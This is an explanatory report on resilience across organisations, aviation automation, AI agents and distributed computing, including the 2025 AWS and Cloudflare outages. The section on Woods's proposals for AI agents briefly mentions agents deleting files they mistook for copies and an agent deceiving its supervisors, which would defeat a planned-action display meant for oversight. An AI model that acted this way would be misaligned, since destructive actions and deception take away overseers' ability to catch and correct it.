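
In a simple queueing model, a repair crew gets jobs at random times, and the jobs vary randomly in length. If the crew is busy for a fraction ρ of the time, a job waits on average ρ/(1 − ρ) times the average job length before the crew starts it. That is four times the average job length if the crew is busy 80% of the time, and 19 times if it is busy 95% of the time. The busier crew costs less per job, so a manager who looks only at cost will prefer it.

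Now suppose the number of jobs rises by 10%. The first crew becomes 88% busy, and its average wait rises to about seven job lengths. The second crew would need to work 104.5% of the time to keep up, so its queue grows for as long as the extra demand lasts.

The model leaves out most of what interests Woods, because the crew in it can't change the way they work. A real crew could postpone minor jobs, borrow staff or make temporary repairs. A reserve can therefore be staff doing useful work that can wait, rather than staff standing idle, if they know which work that is and have permission to drop it. Woods (2019) describes these arrangements as "preparatory investments" in the ability to adapt later.

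The theory doesn't specify how large the investment should be. That depends on how quickly demand can grow, how long help takes to arrive and how bad it is to run short. The fire commander could roughly estimate all three, but a manager preparing for something entirely new may not be able to.

### Three ways to fail

Woods and his colleague Branlat identified three patterns in how adaptive systems break down, and used urban firefighting to illustrate them.

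The first is falling behind, which Woods calls *decompensation*. As problems multiply, a system uses up its capacity to respond, and each new response arrives too late for the situation it was meant to deal with. This happens to the commander who calls for one crew at a time, always after she needs it. She works harder and harder, and from outside she may seem to be coping until just before she runs out of capacity. Anticipating problems helps because she can then act while she still has capacity.

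People can also work against each other even when each is doing their job sensibly. One fire crew might spray water through a window to cool a room and drive scalding steam towards another crew searching inside. More crews wouldn't help, and might make things worse, because the problem is a lack of coordination.

The last pattern is holding on to outdated methods. The commander may keep her crews inside because that was the right decision ten minutes ago, even though the fire has since weakened the floor. Woods's example is the breakup of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Managers under schedule pressure discounted evidence that the shuttle was operating well outside its limits. An organisation can avoid this by revising its understanding of the situation before an accident forces it to.

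These patterns need different remedies, so it matters which one an organisation is facing. If an ambulance service sends every crew to the wrong address because its map is out of date, more ambulances won't help.

### The Dutch railway test

In *Graceful extensibility in asset management* (2021), Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues made a first attempt to test the theory on a real project. They studied the V250, a high-speed train that Dutch and Belgian operators bought for the route between Amsterdam and Brussels.

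The operators had little experience of designing and building high-speed trains, so they signed a contract that left both jobs to the supplier. The contract was supposed to transfer the risk, but it also limited their chances to spot problems early. Deliveries ran five years late. The trains entered service in winter, on 9 December 2012, despite technical failures during trials. On 17 January, after repeated problems and an incident in which ice caused one train to lose a base plate, the operators withdrew all of them. They had cancelled the older service when the new one began, so passengers had no fallback.

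The researchers broke the ten proto-theorems into 24 smaller patterns before comparing the theory with the case. They went through reports, videos and internal memos, labelled 430 pieces of evidence and kept the 176 that were relevant to the theory. They found 21 of the 24 patterns.

For example, the theory implies that units in trouble need their neighbours to share information and capacity. Here, the supplier didn't share everything it knew about defects, and the companies mostly collected and analysed data for their own use. The operators extended their capacity by setting up a helpdesk for drivers and putting extra staff on platforms. But contracts and fixed plans restricted what else they could change, and problems arose faster than they were solved.

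The three missing patterns are central to the theory, so the support is weaker than it sounds. The researchers didn't find anyone using capacity for manoeuvre or judging risk by how much of it remained, and they found no evidence for the distinction between base and extended capacity. They explain that capacity for manoeuvre is a new idea that nobody can yet measure. They still recommend that railways adopt it as a performance indicator, but railways would first need a way to measure it.

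Many of the patterns that did match are also very general. One is that units under pressure search for better ways to operate, which is probably true of almost any troubled project. Moerman and colleagues chose a case already known as a failure and compared it with only one theory. Rasmussen's account of cost pressure, or ordinary over-optimism, could explain much of the same evidence. One researcher did all the labelling, and the railway organisation reviewed it, but no second researcher checked it independently. The researchers acknowledge that relying on one theory and one person's labelling limits the study.

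Official evaluations of the V250 project favoured a central "system integrator" with authority over all of it. Woods's theory gives a reason for caution, since no central office sees everything. But the project suffered from a lack of coordination, which an integrator might have reduced. One failed project can't show which arrangement would have worked better.

A better test would compare successful and failed train introductions, and have researchers estimate each project's reserves before they know how it turned out. Testing narrower claims would also help, because Woods applies the same rules to cells, hearts, organisations and societies. A theory that broad can be a good source of questions about a system, but it is hard to prove wrong.

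### Ironies of automation

When a machine reaches its limits, a person often has to take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is a problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers often automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, but they automate the parts they understand and leave the hardest parts, including emergencies that nobody foresaw, to the people they didn't trust with the easy ones.

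Automation also makes people worse at those parts. Operators lose skills they rarely use, and most people are bad at watching a machine that almost never requires them to act. Better automation makes both problems worse. Pilots get regular practice if an autopilot hands over control on one flight in ten, but if it does so on one flight in 10,000, a pilot may go most of a career without a real handover and then face the first one in an emergency. Simulator training helps, but only with failures that somebody thought to simulate.

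In a later assessment of Bainbridge's paper, Strauch credits her with foreseeing problems that have since led to accidents. He thinks Rasmussen's work on how people operate industrial processes was perhaps her most important influence.

In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the pilots couldn't overcome software that Boeing had added to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The software relied on one sensor, and when that sensor gave false readings, it pushed down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally. If the pilots countered it, it could start again five seconds later. Boeing hadn't described the software in the pilots' manuals or training, so the first crew had to fight a system they didn't know existed. The second crew knew more and switched off the power that the software used to move the tail. But the aircraft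 was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand, so they switched the power back on, and the software pushed the nose down again.

### Eighteen aviation incidents and accidents

Rayo and colleagues re-analysed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents in *How Automation Behaviors Helped and Hindered Abnormal Operations* (2025) to see what the automation contributed. They traced how mismatches developed between the crew, the machines and the actual situation, and how people resolved them. Woods lists their findings in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, a slide deck from December 2025.

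Some automated systems constrained, counteracted or overrode crews who were trying to fix a worsening situation. Others masked faults in one another. For example, suppose an engine slowly loses power and the autopilot keeps the aircraft straight by correcting more and more strongly. The crew notice nothing unusual, even though the autopilot is approaching what Woods calls saturation, the point where it can't correct any further. When it reaches that point, it disconnects and the aircraft rolls sharply. The pilots have to find out what is wrong while recovering from a state they would never have let the aircraft reach.

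Rayo and colleagues found late and abrupt handovers of this kind. They also found that crews couldn't always tell which system controlled what, or when the automation had changed its own settings. Automation could also speed events up, leaving crews less time than they expected to diagnose a fault.

Some safety features missed a fault and delayed the crew's diagnosis, while others raised false alarms that led crews to take the wrong action. Links between systems let a fault in one spread to others, and were sometimes so complicated that they hid the fact that supposedly redundant systems could all fail together. This supports Perrow's warning that an added safeguard is also another part that can interact with the rest of the system.

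Crews were nevertheless central to resolving these problems, usually by changing which automated systems were on and what each was doing. This matters for deciding how many pilots an airliner needs, which the FAA's *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (2023) also addresses. If a designer removes a pilot because the automation rarely needs one, the aircraft may lose the part of the system that copes when the automation goes wrong.

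The eighteen cases can't show how often any of this happens, because they leave out the many flights on which automation prevented a problem. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, an earlier review of cockpit automation, reported safety and cost benefits as well as the new problems. The evidence gives designers a good list of failures to look for, but it doesn't show that aircraft would be safer with less automation.

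Poor displays may also cause much of the trouble. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* argues that crews need to see what the automation is trying to do, whether it can do it, whether its data are valid, whether it is close to a limit and how to intervene. Such a display would have helped in the engine example. It would have done less for the pilots of the second 737 MAX, who also needed a way to stop the software and still control the tail. Both explanations can be true, but better displays are usually cheaper than redesigning how much authority each system has, so a company has a reason to prefer the display explanation even when it is incomplete.

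### Woods's proposals for AI agents

An *AI agent* is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, with limited human direction. Woods worries that companies are giving such agents more authority without learning from aviation. He cites the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about "literal-minded" machines. Such a machine does what would be right if its model of the world were correct, and can't detect when that model is wrong. The 737 MAX software behaved this way, and so does an agent that deletes files because it has mistaken them for copies.

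Woods is also concerned about what happens between agents. Several agents and people may work on overlapping tasks, and one agent's reasonable action can upset another's plan. He makes five proposals, at very different stages of development:

| Proposal | What exists, according to Woods |
|---|---|
| Study how automation helps and hinders during incidents | Rayo and colleagues' study of aviation |
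| Help people change which agents are active, and what each may do, as events unfold | Very little support, although the task places heavy demands on people |
| Show what agents are about to do next | Custom examples and an online demonstration, but no tools that work at scale |
| Have agents adapt before they reach saturation | Mathematical and realistic demonstrations in flight automation and digital services |
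| Test how well agents and people coordinate when something disrupts their work | Modelling methods and design guidelines, with some study results |

Woods is describing work from his own field, including some of his own. He cites no trial of any proposal on a working group of today's AI agents.

A log records what an agent has already done, so a supervisor reading it may learn of a problem too late to intervene. Woods proposes a "What's Next Diagram" that would show the agents' upcoming actions alongside other events. If one agent were about to restart a database while another was copying data from it, a supervisor could see the conflict and stop one of them.

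This is harder with AI agents than with an autopilot. Engineers can work out in advance what an autopilot will do in each of its fixed modes, but an AI agent can invent a new plan halfway through a task. The diagram could show the agent's own stated plan, but it would then be only as accurate as that statement, and it would fail completely if the agent were deceiving its supervisors. Limits on what the agent can do would still be necessary. Supervisors also may not have time to read the diagram and act on it if the agents take hundreds of actions a minute.

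Adapting before saturation has the best technical support of the proposals that go beyond studying past incidents. Woods cites a demonstration in flight automation, where engineers can calculate how much further a control surface can move. An autopilot that reports this figure can warn the crew before the surface reaches its limit. Some equivalents for an AI agent are easy to measure, such as the time, money or computing power it has left. But an agent can have plenty of all three and still be unable to cope with a problem it doesn't understand. Nobody has a way to measure that, which is the same difficulty that Moerman and colleagues had with the railway.

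The last proposal, testing coordination under disruption, doesn't need such a gauge. Suppose four agents and two engineers are moving a company's records to new servers. Halfway through, the testers shut down a server and change which records are most urgent. They watch whether the agents notice, whether the agents get in one another's way, and whether the engineers can redirect them in time. They keep watching after work resumes, because a group may handle the interruption well and still lose track of half-finished tasks. Testing each agent separately, without disruptions, would reveal none of this.

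Woods also reports a study of AI assistance that makes such tests look worthwhile. The AI sometimes helped and sometimes did harm, depending on how hard the problem was. Having it explain itself didn't improve how well the person and the AI performed together. So if testers use only easy problems, they may approve an assistant that makes people worse at the hard ones, where they most need help.

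## How do distributed computer systems survive the failure of their parts?

Computing also has networks of the kind David Woods describes. A *distributed system* is a group of computers that work as one service over a network, and any of them can fail while the rest keep running. If a machine breaks down once every three years on average, a service with 10,000 machines loses about nine a day. Engineers can't prevent these failures, so they try to keep the service running despite them. They also try to avoid a *cascading failure*, which spreads because each failed part puts more load on the others or sends them bad input.

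### A machine that doesn't answer

Suppose a theatre's website sends a payment server a request to charge a customer £40 and gets no reply. The server may have crashed, be running slowly, or be working normally behind a broken connection. O'Reilly's *What Is Resiliency?* mentions a network that went down because rabbits had chewed the cables. The server may also have charged the customer and sent a reply that was lost.

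The website can't distinguish between any of these. Engineers call the problem *partial failure*, in which some parts of a system fail while others keep running, and the working parts often can't detect what happened. Engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, warn that it isn't always possible to know whether something failed.

The right response depends on the cause, but the website has to act without knowing what the cause is. If the server is dead, the website should use another one. If the server is slow, the website should wait. If only the reply went missing, a second request may charge the customer another £80.

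Brooker (2014), an engineer at AWS, divides the remedies for failure into two kinds of redundancy. A system can resend messages in case some are lost, and keep copies on several machines in case one fails.

### Waiting and trying again

A *timeout* is the longest time a program waits for a reply. Without one, a few stuck requests can disable a whole service. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter from its guide to running large services, describes a service with 1,000 threads, each of which can handle one request at a time. The service gets 1,000 requests a second and each takes a tenth of a second, so only about 100 threads are busy.

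Then 5% of the requests stop completing, and each holds its thread until it times out after 100 seconds. At 50 a second, these requests would need 5,000 threads, five times as many as the service has. About 80% of all requests now fail, although only 5% had a problem of their own. With a timeout of one second, the stuck requests would have held just 50 threads.

A timeout can also be too short, so that the program gives up on servers that were about to answer. AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* suggests choosing an acceptable rate of false timeouts, such as one in 1,000, then setting the timeout to the time within which 99.9% of requests finish. This works badly if nearly all requests take the same time, because a small slowdown then pushes most of them past the timeout at once.

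After a timeout, a *client* (any program that sends requests) can *retry*, which often works because many failures are brief. But AWS calls retries "selfish" because each one takes more of the server's time to improve one client's chances. If the server is failing because it is overloaded, retries add to its work.

Engineers therefore use *exponential backoff*, which makes clients wait longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four, up to some maximum. They also add a random delay, called *jitter*, because a thousand clients that failed together would otherwise all retry together one second later. These delays slow the response for the user. Backoff only postpones work, so engineers also limit the number of retries. According to AWS's *Retry behavior*, the company's standard software for customers now combines backoff and jitter with a retry quota.

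Limits on each program aren't enough if several layers of a system retry independently. In Google's example, a browser calls a web server, which calls a second server, which calls a database. The browser and both servers each make up to four attempts. If the database is failing, one click produces:

- four attempts by the second server each time the web server calls it;
- 4 × 4 = 16 attempts each time the browser calls the web server;
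- 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts in total.

When three layers each make up to four attempts, a database that was too busy for one request can get 64. AWS calculates that five layers with three attempts each would multiply the load by 243. Each layer's team may have sensibly chosen a modest number like four, but as with the decisions that preceded the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, the danger comes from a combination that nobody chose. AWS generally prefers to retry at only one layer, though a retry at the top may repeat work that the lower layers had already finished.

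The theatre's website still has to avoid charging its customer twice. Engineers solve this by making the operation *idempotent*, meaning that doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a price to £40 is idempotent, but taking £40 from a customer isn't, so the website can attach a unique number to each payment. If the server receives a number it has already processed, it sends back the earlier result and takes no money. Tisdall notes in *How AWS builds things* that the server has to store past requests and their results for a while. A retry that arrives after the server has deleted the record could charge the customer again.

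### Limiting the spread

A *circuit breaker* stops a client from calling a server after too many calls have failed. This reduces the load on the server, and users get a quick error message instead of a long wait. But AWS warns that circuit breakers give a system a second way of behaving that is hard to test, and that they can considerably delay recovery. AWS prefers to give each client a small allowance of retries that refills slowly.

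A circuit breaker can also cut off parts that still work. Suppose a database splits its customers' records evenly across ten sections and one section fails. A breaker that cuts off the whole database extends the failure from 10% of customers to all of them. Amazon's Mike Haken, quoted in InfoQ (2025), says the company uses breakers selectively and matches them to the parts that are likely to fail together.

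*Compartments* limit damage the way watertight bulkheads limit flooding in a ship. Each customer or task gets a share of the resources and can't use more. Google suggests, for example, that no client should occupy more than 25% of a server's threads. If the stuck requests in the earlier example had all come from one client, they would have held 250 threads and left 750 for everyone else, far more than the 100 the service normally needs. However, that client's healthy requests would have failed along with its stuck ones. Compartments also waste some capacity on ordinary days, because a client at its limit can't borrow idle threads.

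### Turning work away

*Load shedding* means refusing some requests so that the server can finish the rest. AWS compares it with a busy restaurant where the staff take orders and deliver food but stop doing side jobs. They can't put those jobs off forever, because supplies such as chips and salsa eventually run out.

Past a certain point, the more requests a server keeps waiting in a queue, the less work it finishes in time to be useful. A request that takes a tenth of a second to process will take 1.1 seconds in total if the queue in front of it is ten times as long as the number of threads. By the time the server reaches the oldest requests, the users who sent them may have given up. Uber therefore serves the newest requests first when its systems are under pressure.

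Load shedding leaves some users with an error, and it is hard to know when to start it. Google's *Handling Overload* explains that requests differ greatly in how much work they need, so a limit of 1,000 requests a second may be too high one day and too low the next. A server can also be too busy even to refuse requests, since refusing them takes some work.

A *degraded mode* gives users an answer that takes less computation instead of no answer. For example, a search engine might search only the part of its data that it keeps in memory. Apart from the loss of quality, the main risk is that the mode may not work when engineers need it, because they rarely use it. Google recommends regularly running a few servers near overload to check that the mode works. Lisanne Bainbridge saw the same problem in operators who rarely take over from a machine.

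These methods let a service adapt only in ways that someone has planned. A server can drop pictures from a page if a programmer has written code for it. The technician at the flooded hospital, by contrast, had no plan to follow when he rigged up a pump from the laundry.

### Why surviving two crashes takes five copies

None of the methods so far helps if the only machine storing the theatre's count of sold seats breaks down. The usual solution is *replication*, which means keeping copies of the count, or *replicas*, on several machines.

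Two replicas aren't enough. If the link between them breaks, neither can detect whether the other has crashed. They may sell the same seat twice if both keep selling. If both stop, the broken link has halted all sales, whereas a single copy would have kept selling.

The replicas can avoid this by voting. Suppose there are *n* replicas, and the service must keep working after any *f* of them crash. It can't wait for more than *n* − *f* replies, because the others may never answer. But the silent replicas may be alive on the other side of a broken link, where they could form a group of their own and sell the same seat. To prevent this, any two groups of *n* − *f* replicas must have at least one member in common, which will refuse to sell a seat it has already sold. Two groups are certain to overlap only if together they have more than *n* members:

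2(*n* − *f*) > *n*, which means *n* > 2*f*.

Surviving *f* crashes takes at least 2*f* + 1 replicas. To survive two crashes, the theatre needs five replicas and must get three to agree on each sale. Any two groups of three out of five share at least one replica. With four replicas, the service could wait for only two replies, because the other two replicas might have crashed, and two separate pairs could then sell the same seat.

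If the theatre could be certain which machines had crashed, three replicas would be enough to survive two crashes, because the last one could safely carry on alone. It needs five because partial failure rules out that certainty. The theatre also has to wait for a majority of the replicas to respond before each sale, and has to stop selling if it can reach only two of the five. The calculation doesn't show how likely three crashes are, which depends on whether the replicas fail independently.

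### Why three generals are too few

A crashed machine is silent, but a faulty one can send wrong information, and can tell different things to different neighbours. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, described this as a problem for an army camped around an enemy city. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and some of the generals, perhaps including the commander, may be traitors. A solution has to meet two conditions:

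- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

A "traitor" is any part that may do anything at all, such as a machine under an attacker's control or a broken sensor.

Suppose there are three generals, a commander and two lieutenants called Anna and Ben, and one of the three is a traitor. The commander tells Anna to attack, but Ben tells her that the commander ordered him to retreat. Anna can't tell whether Ben is lying or the commander sent them different orders. If Ben is the traitor, the commander is loyal and she has to attack, so she must attack whenever she hears these two messages.

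But the same reasoning applies to Ben. If he receives an order to retreat, he must obey it whatever Anna tells him. A treacherous commander can therefore order Anna to attack and Ben to retreat. Both are loyal and will obey, which breaks the first condition.

A fourth general, Clara, solves the problem. Each lieutenant now tells the other two what order they received, and each follows the majority of the three orders they have heard about:

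| | Orders from the commander | What the loyal lieutenants count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ben is the traitor** | "Attack" to all three | Two "attack" and, if Ben lies, one "retreat" | Anna and Clara attack |
| **The commander is the traitor** | "Attack" to Anna and Clara, "retreat" to Ben | Two "attack", one "retreat" | All three lieutenants attack |

Coping with *f* traitors takes 3*f* + 1 generals. Suppose six generals had a method for coping with two traitors. Then three generals could use it by each playing the parts of two of the six. A single traitor among the three would control only two parts, so the method would let three generals cope with one traitor. But three generals can't do that, so no method lets six cope with two.

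The voting argument gives the same number for replicas that may be slow as well as dishonest. If *f* replicas may be dishonest, any two groups of *n* − *f* replicas must share more than *f* members to guarantee that at least one shared member is honest. This requires 2(*n* − *f*) − *n* > *f*, which means *n* > 3*f*. With four replicas, one of them dishonest, any two groups of three share at least two members, so at least one shared member is honest.

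The generals' proof assumes that every message arrives unaltered, that its receiver knows who sent it, and that a missing message can be detected. It also assumes that lieutenants can lie about what the commander told them. Unforgeable signatures would prevent such lies, because Ben would have to show Anna the commander's signed order. Pease, Shostak and Lamport had found in an earlier paper, *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, that 2*f* + 1 processors are enough with digital signatures. Lamport and colleagues then showed that loyal lieutenants can agree on one signed order however many traitors there are. But if the generals choose a plan by majority vote, loyal generals still have to outnumber traitors.

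Reaching agreement also takes many messages. With the unsigned method, four generals need nine messages to agree on one order, while seven generals, who can cope with two traitors, need 156. Agreement doesn't make the decision a good one, since loyal generals who all rely on the same bad map will make the same mistake.

### An overload that outlasts its cause

Even a service whose machines all work can fail for hours. Suppose a ticket service can process 1,000 requests a second and normally gets 800. Clients give up after two seconds and make up to three attempts. Then a popular show goes on sale:

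1. For 20 seconds, customers send 1,500 new requests a second. The queue grows by 500 a second.
2. After four seconds, 2,000 requests are waiting, so a new request has to wait two seconds. From now on, clients give up before they get an answer, and try again.
3. The server can't tell that these clients have given up. It goes on processing 1,000 requests a second, but the answers arrive too late for anyone to use.
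4. The rush ends and customers again make 800 new requests a second. But every request now fails and clients try each one three times, so the server gets 2,400 a second. The queue keeps growing, which makes the next requests fail too.

Without retries, the rush would have left 10,000 requests in the queue. The server could have processed them in 50 seconds with its spare capacity of 200 a second.

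Retries cause this collapse only because the server also wastes work on requests whose clients have given up. If each second it could instantly refuse the requests it had no time for and finish 1,000 others before their clients gave up, it would soon catch up, since only 800 new requests arrive each second. This is why starting load shedding early matters.

Bronson and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, called this kind of collapse a *metastable failure*. A temporary *trigger* overloads the system, then a feedback loop, the *sustaining effect*, keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. The system is like C. S. Holling's ball, which rolls over a rim into another bowl. At 800 new requests a second, the ticket service can stay in a state where every request succeeds or in one where every request fails.

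Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because people in health care, operations research and control systems already knew about such problems. He also noticed that its lessons for organisations resembled Jens Rasmussen's.

### Why the load has to fall so far

The operators of the ticket service might expect it to recover when the rush ends, since 800 is less than 1,000. But retries can triple the load. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, derived a safe limit by dividing a system's normal capacity by the largest factor by which feedback can worsen the overload. Below this limit, a system always recovers once the trigger has gone. For a capacity of 1,000 and a normal load of 800, the limits are:

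| Attempts allowed per request | Largest load with retries | New requests a second below which the service always recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 500 |
| 3 | 2,400 | 333 |
| 4 | 3,200 | 250 |
| No limit | No limit | None |

If each request is tried up to three times, the operators would have to cut new requests from 800 a second to below 333 to be sure of recovery, which means turning away nearly three in five. They could instead raise capacity above 2,400 requests a second, but few companies have that many spare machines. They could also stop the retries, though this may require a software update on customers' phones.

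If overloaded servers crash, operators have to cut the load more deeply. Google describes a service that works at 10,000 requests a second and starts crashing at 11,000. Reducing the load to 9,000 almost certainly won't help, because most of the servers are down. If only a tenth of them are healthy, the load has to fall to about 1,000. When every server is repeatedly crashing, Google suggests fixing the trigger and then rejecting nearly all traffic, even though this temporarily makes the outage worse for nearly all users. Operators admit perhaps 1% of traffic until most servers are healthy, and then slowly admit more.

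A company could avoid all this by never taking more than 333 requests a second, but two-thirds of its capacity would then stand idle. Huang and colleagues give another example of efficiency creating this danger. A database can answer 300 requests a second. Its operator adds a *cache*, a fast store of recent answers that handles 90% of requests, so the service can take 3,000. If the cache fails at that load, the database gets ten times as many requests as it can answer. A USENIX (2024) conference talk argued that running in a vulnerable state is acceptable if operators understand their workload, design the system to resist triggers and protect its weak parts. That is reasonable for a ticket shop, which would lose only some sales if its operators were wrong.

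Huang and colleagues searched public incident reports to find out how often metastable failures happen. The USENIX (2022) slides for their talk put the number of reports at more than 600. They found 21 cases and added one from inside Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and operators cut load in response to more than half. The longest failure lasted over three days. At least four of the 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable.

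These figures show that the problem is widespread, but they don't give its rate. Companies mostly publish reports on severe outages, and many reports had too little detail, so the researchers had to judge what counted.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that overload is often only a symptom. They blame parts whose attempts to recover disrupt one another, combined with poor decisions about which work to do first. In the ticket service, the clients retry because they have had no reply, and the server works through its queue in order. Each rule is sensible on its own, but together they keep the service down, a harmful interaction like the one between the legs and software of the Mars Polar Lander.

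Farahbakhsh and colleagues tested this in a simulation of a server that could process 35 requests per step and normally received 30. A long enough surge caused a permanent collapse. Exponential backoff prevented the collapse, as did having the server handle first attempts before retries, which avoided backoff's delays. They also studied a gaming company's system in which the number of active servers kept rising and falling, a failure that engineers could miss if they watch only for overload.

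If they are right, some companies could avoid metastable failures without buying much spare capacity. But the method only works if the server can tell retries from first attempts, and the researchers call it a modest first step towards software that companies could use. These failures are also hard to find in advance, because a large service has too many combinations of settings and loads to test them all. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) propose using mathematical models and simulations to find the most dangerous combinations, which engineers can then test on more realistic copies of the service.

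## What do large outages and deliberate failure tests teach?

Large online services use timeouts, replicas and most of the other protections engineers have devised against component failure, but they still go down. Researchers have studied hundreds of failures to find out why, and companies sometimes publish detailed accounts of their worst outages. Engineers also break things on purpose to find weak points before an accident exposes them.

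### Errors the software had already noticed

Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, studied five widely used programs that store or process data across many machines: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. They drew 198 severe failures at random from the developers' bug records, about 40 for each program. Two people independently examined each failure, and the team reproduced 73 of them.

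In 48 of the 198 failures, all or most users lost access or data, although the developers had designed these programs to keep working when parts broke. In 92% of these catastrophic failures, the software detected an error it could have survived, but its error-handling code did the wrong thing. Faulty error handling played a part in only 25% of the less serious failures.

Programmers had often barely written the error-handling code. In a quarter of the catastrophic failures, the program ignored the error or only logged it. In one case, a programmer had left the comment "TODO" instead of writing code to handle the error, and the omission brought down a cluster of 4,000 machines. Yuan and colleagues judged that simple tests of the error-handling code would have exposed the fault in 58% of the catastrophic failures.

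One of the subtler faults occurred in HDFS, which keeps several copies of each block of data. A client with faulty memory read one copy, wrongly identified it as damaged and reported this to the server. It then did the same with the other copies. The server accepted every report and marked the data as permanently lost. The copies gave no protection because the server relied on one faulty client's reports about all of them. This resembles the Byzantine generals problem, in which some participants send false information to the others.

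Testers could have triggered 98% of the 198 failures with three machines or fewer, so they wouldn't have needed a copy of the whole system. However, 77% of the failures required more than one event, and the order of events usually mattered. Yuan and colleagues also wrote a program that searches code for three kinds of simple mistake in error handling. In nine systems, it found 143 problems that the developers confirmed or fixed.

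The 92% figure depends heavily on HBase, which had 21 of the 48 catastrophic failures, compared with only two in Cassandra. The study also covers mainly software bugs because it left out discussion forums, where users tend to report wrong settings.

### Backups that didn't take over

Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016), in *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, studied whole services instead of single programs. They searched news and company reports about 32 services, including Gmail, Netflix and Dropbox, and found 597 unplanned outages between 2009 and 2015. Twenty-five of the services averaged less than 99.9% uptime, and the true figures are probably worse, because companies don't report every outage.

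These services had plenty of backups, so the researchers asked why the backups hadn't saved them. A backup helps only if the system notices the failure, switches over correctly and has a backup that works. They found outages in which each of these steps went wrong:

- Monitoring software missed a memory leak, so nothing told the system to switch.
- A control device couldn't synchronise the backup generators after the mains power failed.
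- The main and backup network devices had the same memory fault, a common-cause failure.

In some outages, the attempt to recover caused the damage. In one, a bug crashed some servers, and the system sent their traffic to the healthy ones, which started a cascading failure.

Upgrades accounted for 16% of the causes that companies named, network failures and bugs for 15% each, and human error for only 4%. By contrast, *Cloud Outages, Fast and Slow* (Gupta, 2025) cites an estimate that human error causes 85% of data-centre outages. The difference probably comes more from how outages are labelled than from the outages themselves. At one company, a faulty upgrade script reinstalled live machines that still held data, which an analyst could call a human error, a bug or an upgrade problem. Gunawi and colleagues observe that automation reduces manual mistakes but moves some of them into the scripts.

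The percentages are also weak evidence because reports on 355 of the 597 outages gave no cause. If companies are more willing to admit to a bad upgrade than to neglected maintenance, the percentages will overstate the share of outages caused by upgrades. The individual cases are more informative because they show how backups can fail.

### AWS, October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, many AWS services in Northern Virginia began to fail, and the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on.

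Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS, which returns its network addresses. An automatic program called the Planner kept writing new lists of these addresses, and another called the Enactor put the lists into use. AWS ran three Enactors in separate locations so that the service could survive the loss of one.

The trigger was an unlucky sequence involving two of them:

1. An Enactor confirmed that its list was newer than the one in use, and then ran into long delays.
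2. Another Enactor put a much newer list into use and started deleting old ones.
3. The slow Enactor finally applied its old list over the new one. Its check was out of date by then.
4. The other Enactor deleted the old list, which was now the one in use.

DynamoDB's name then led to no address, and the deletion also prevented any Enactor from installing a correct list. Engineers had to repair the system by hand, and they restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m. Timing bugs are a familiar problem, and Mytton quotes a study of incidents at Microsoft's Azure cloud that attributed 13% of them to such bugs.

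Meanwhile, the trouble had spread to EC2, the service through which AWS rents out servers. A management program held a "lease" on each physical machine and needed DynamoDB to check in with it every few minutes. Customers' existing servers kept running, but as the leases expired, AWS could no longer start new servers on those machines.

Backlogs delayed the recovery. When DynamoDB came back, the management program had so many leases to renew that each renewal timed out and went back into the queue, much as in a metastable failure. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers eventually limited incoming work and restarted parts of the program, and by 5:28 a.m. every machine had a lease again.

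This released a second backlog, of network settings, so new servers started without a working connection. Automatic health checks found some of these servers unreachable and removed them, then put them back when the next check succeeded. The extra work slowed the health checks, which set off an automatic switch that took usable capacity out of service. Engineers turned the switch off at 9:36 a.m., and the connection errors stopped.

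DynamoDB itself was unavailable for less than three hours. About four-fifths of the disruption came after engineers had repaired the original fault.

Customers couldn't even report problems at first. The AWS support site moved to another region as planned, but a component that checks accounts then returned invalid information, and the site locked out legitimate customers. The site's designers had planned for the component failing to respond, but not for it responding with invalid information.

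### Cloudflare, November 2025

Four weeks later, websites around the world that used Cloudflare began showing error pages. Cloudflare's network passes traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. Cloudflare (2025) published its account of the outage the same day.

A change meant to improve security triggered the outage. At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, engineers adjusted the permissions on a database. One of Cloudflare's programs used this database to build a file of "features", the traits a machine-learning model uses to judge whether a visitor is a person or a bot. After the change, the program's query returned duplicate entries, and the file grew from its usual 60 or so features to more than 200.

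The software that handled traffic had a fixed limit of 200 features so that it could reserve memory in advance. It detected that the new file exceeded this limit, but it had no way to carry on, for instance with the previous file, so it crashed. Yuan and colleagues had found a similar pattern eleven years earlier, in which software detected an error and then mishandled it.

The failure spread quickly because Cloudflare sends a new file to its entire network every few minutes. These frequent updates are justified because attackers change their tactics quickly. Some customers were on an older version of the software, which did not crash but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. As a result, websites that blocked bots turned real people away.

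A wrong diagnosis delayed the repair. At first, only part of the database had the new permissions, so each new file could be good or bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, which seemed more likely when Cloudflare's status page, hosted by another company, went down by coincidence. The engineers stopped the bad files at 14:24 and had most traffic flowing by 14:30. Then a backlog of people trying to log in overloaded the control panel, and the last services didn't recover until 17:06.

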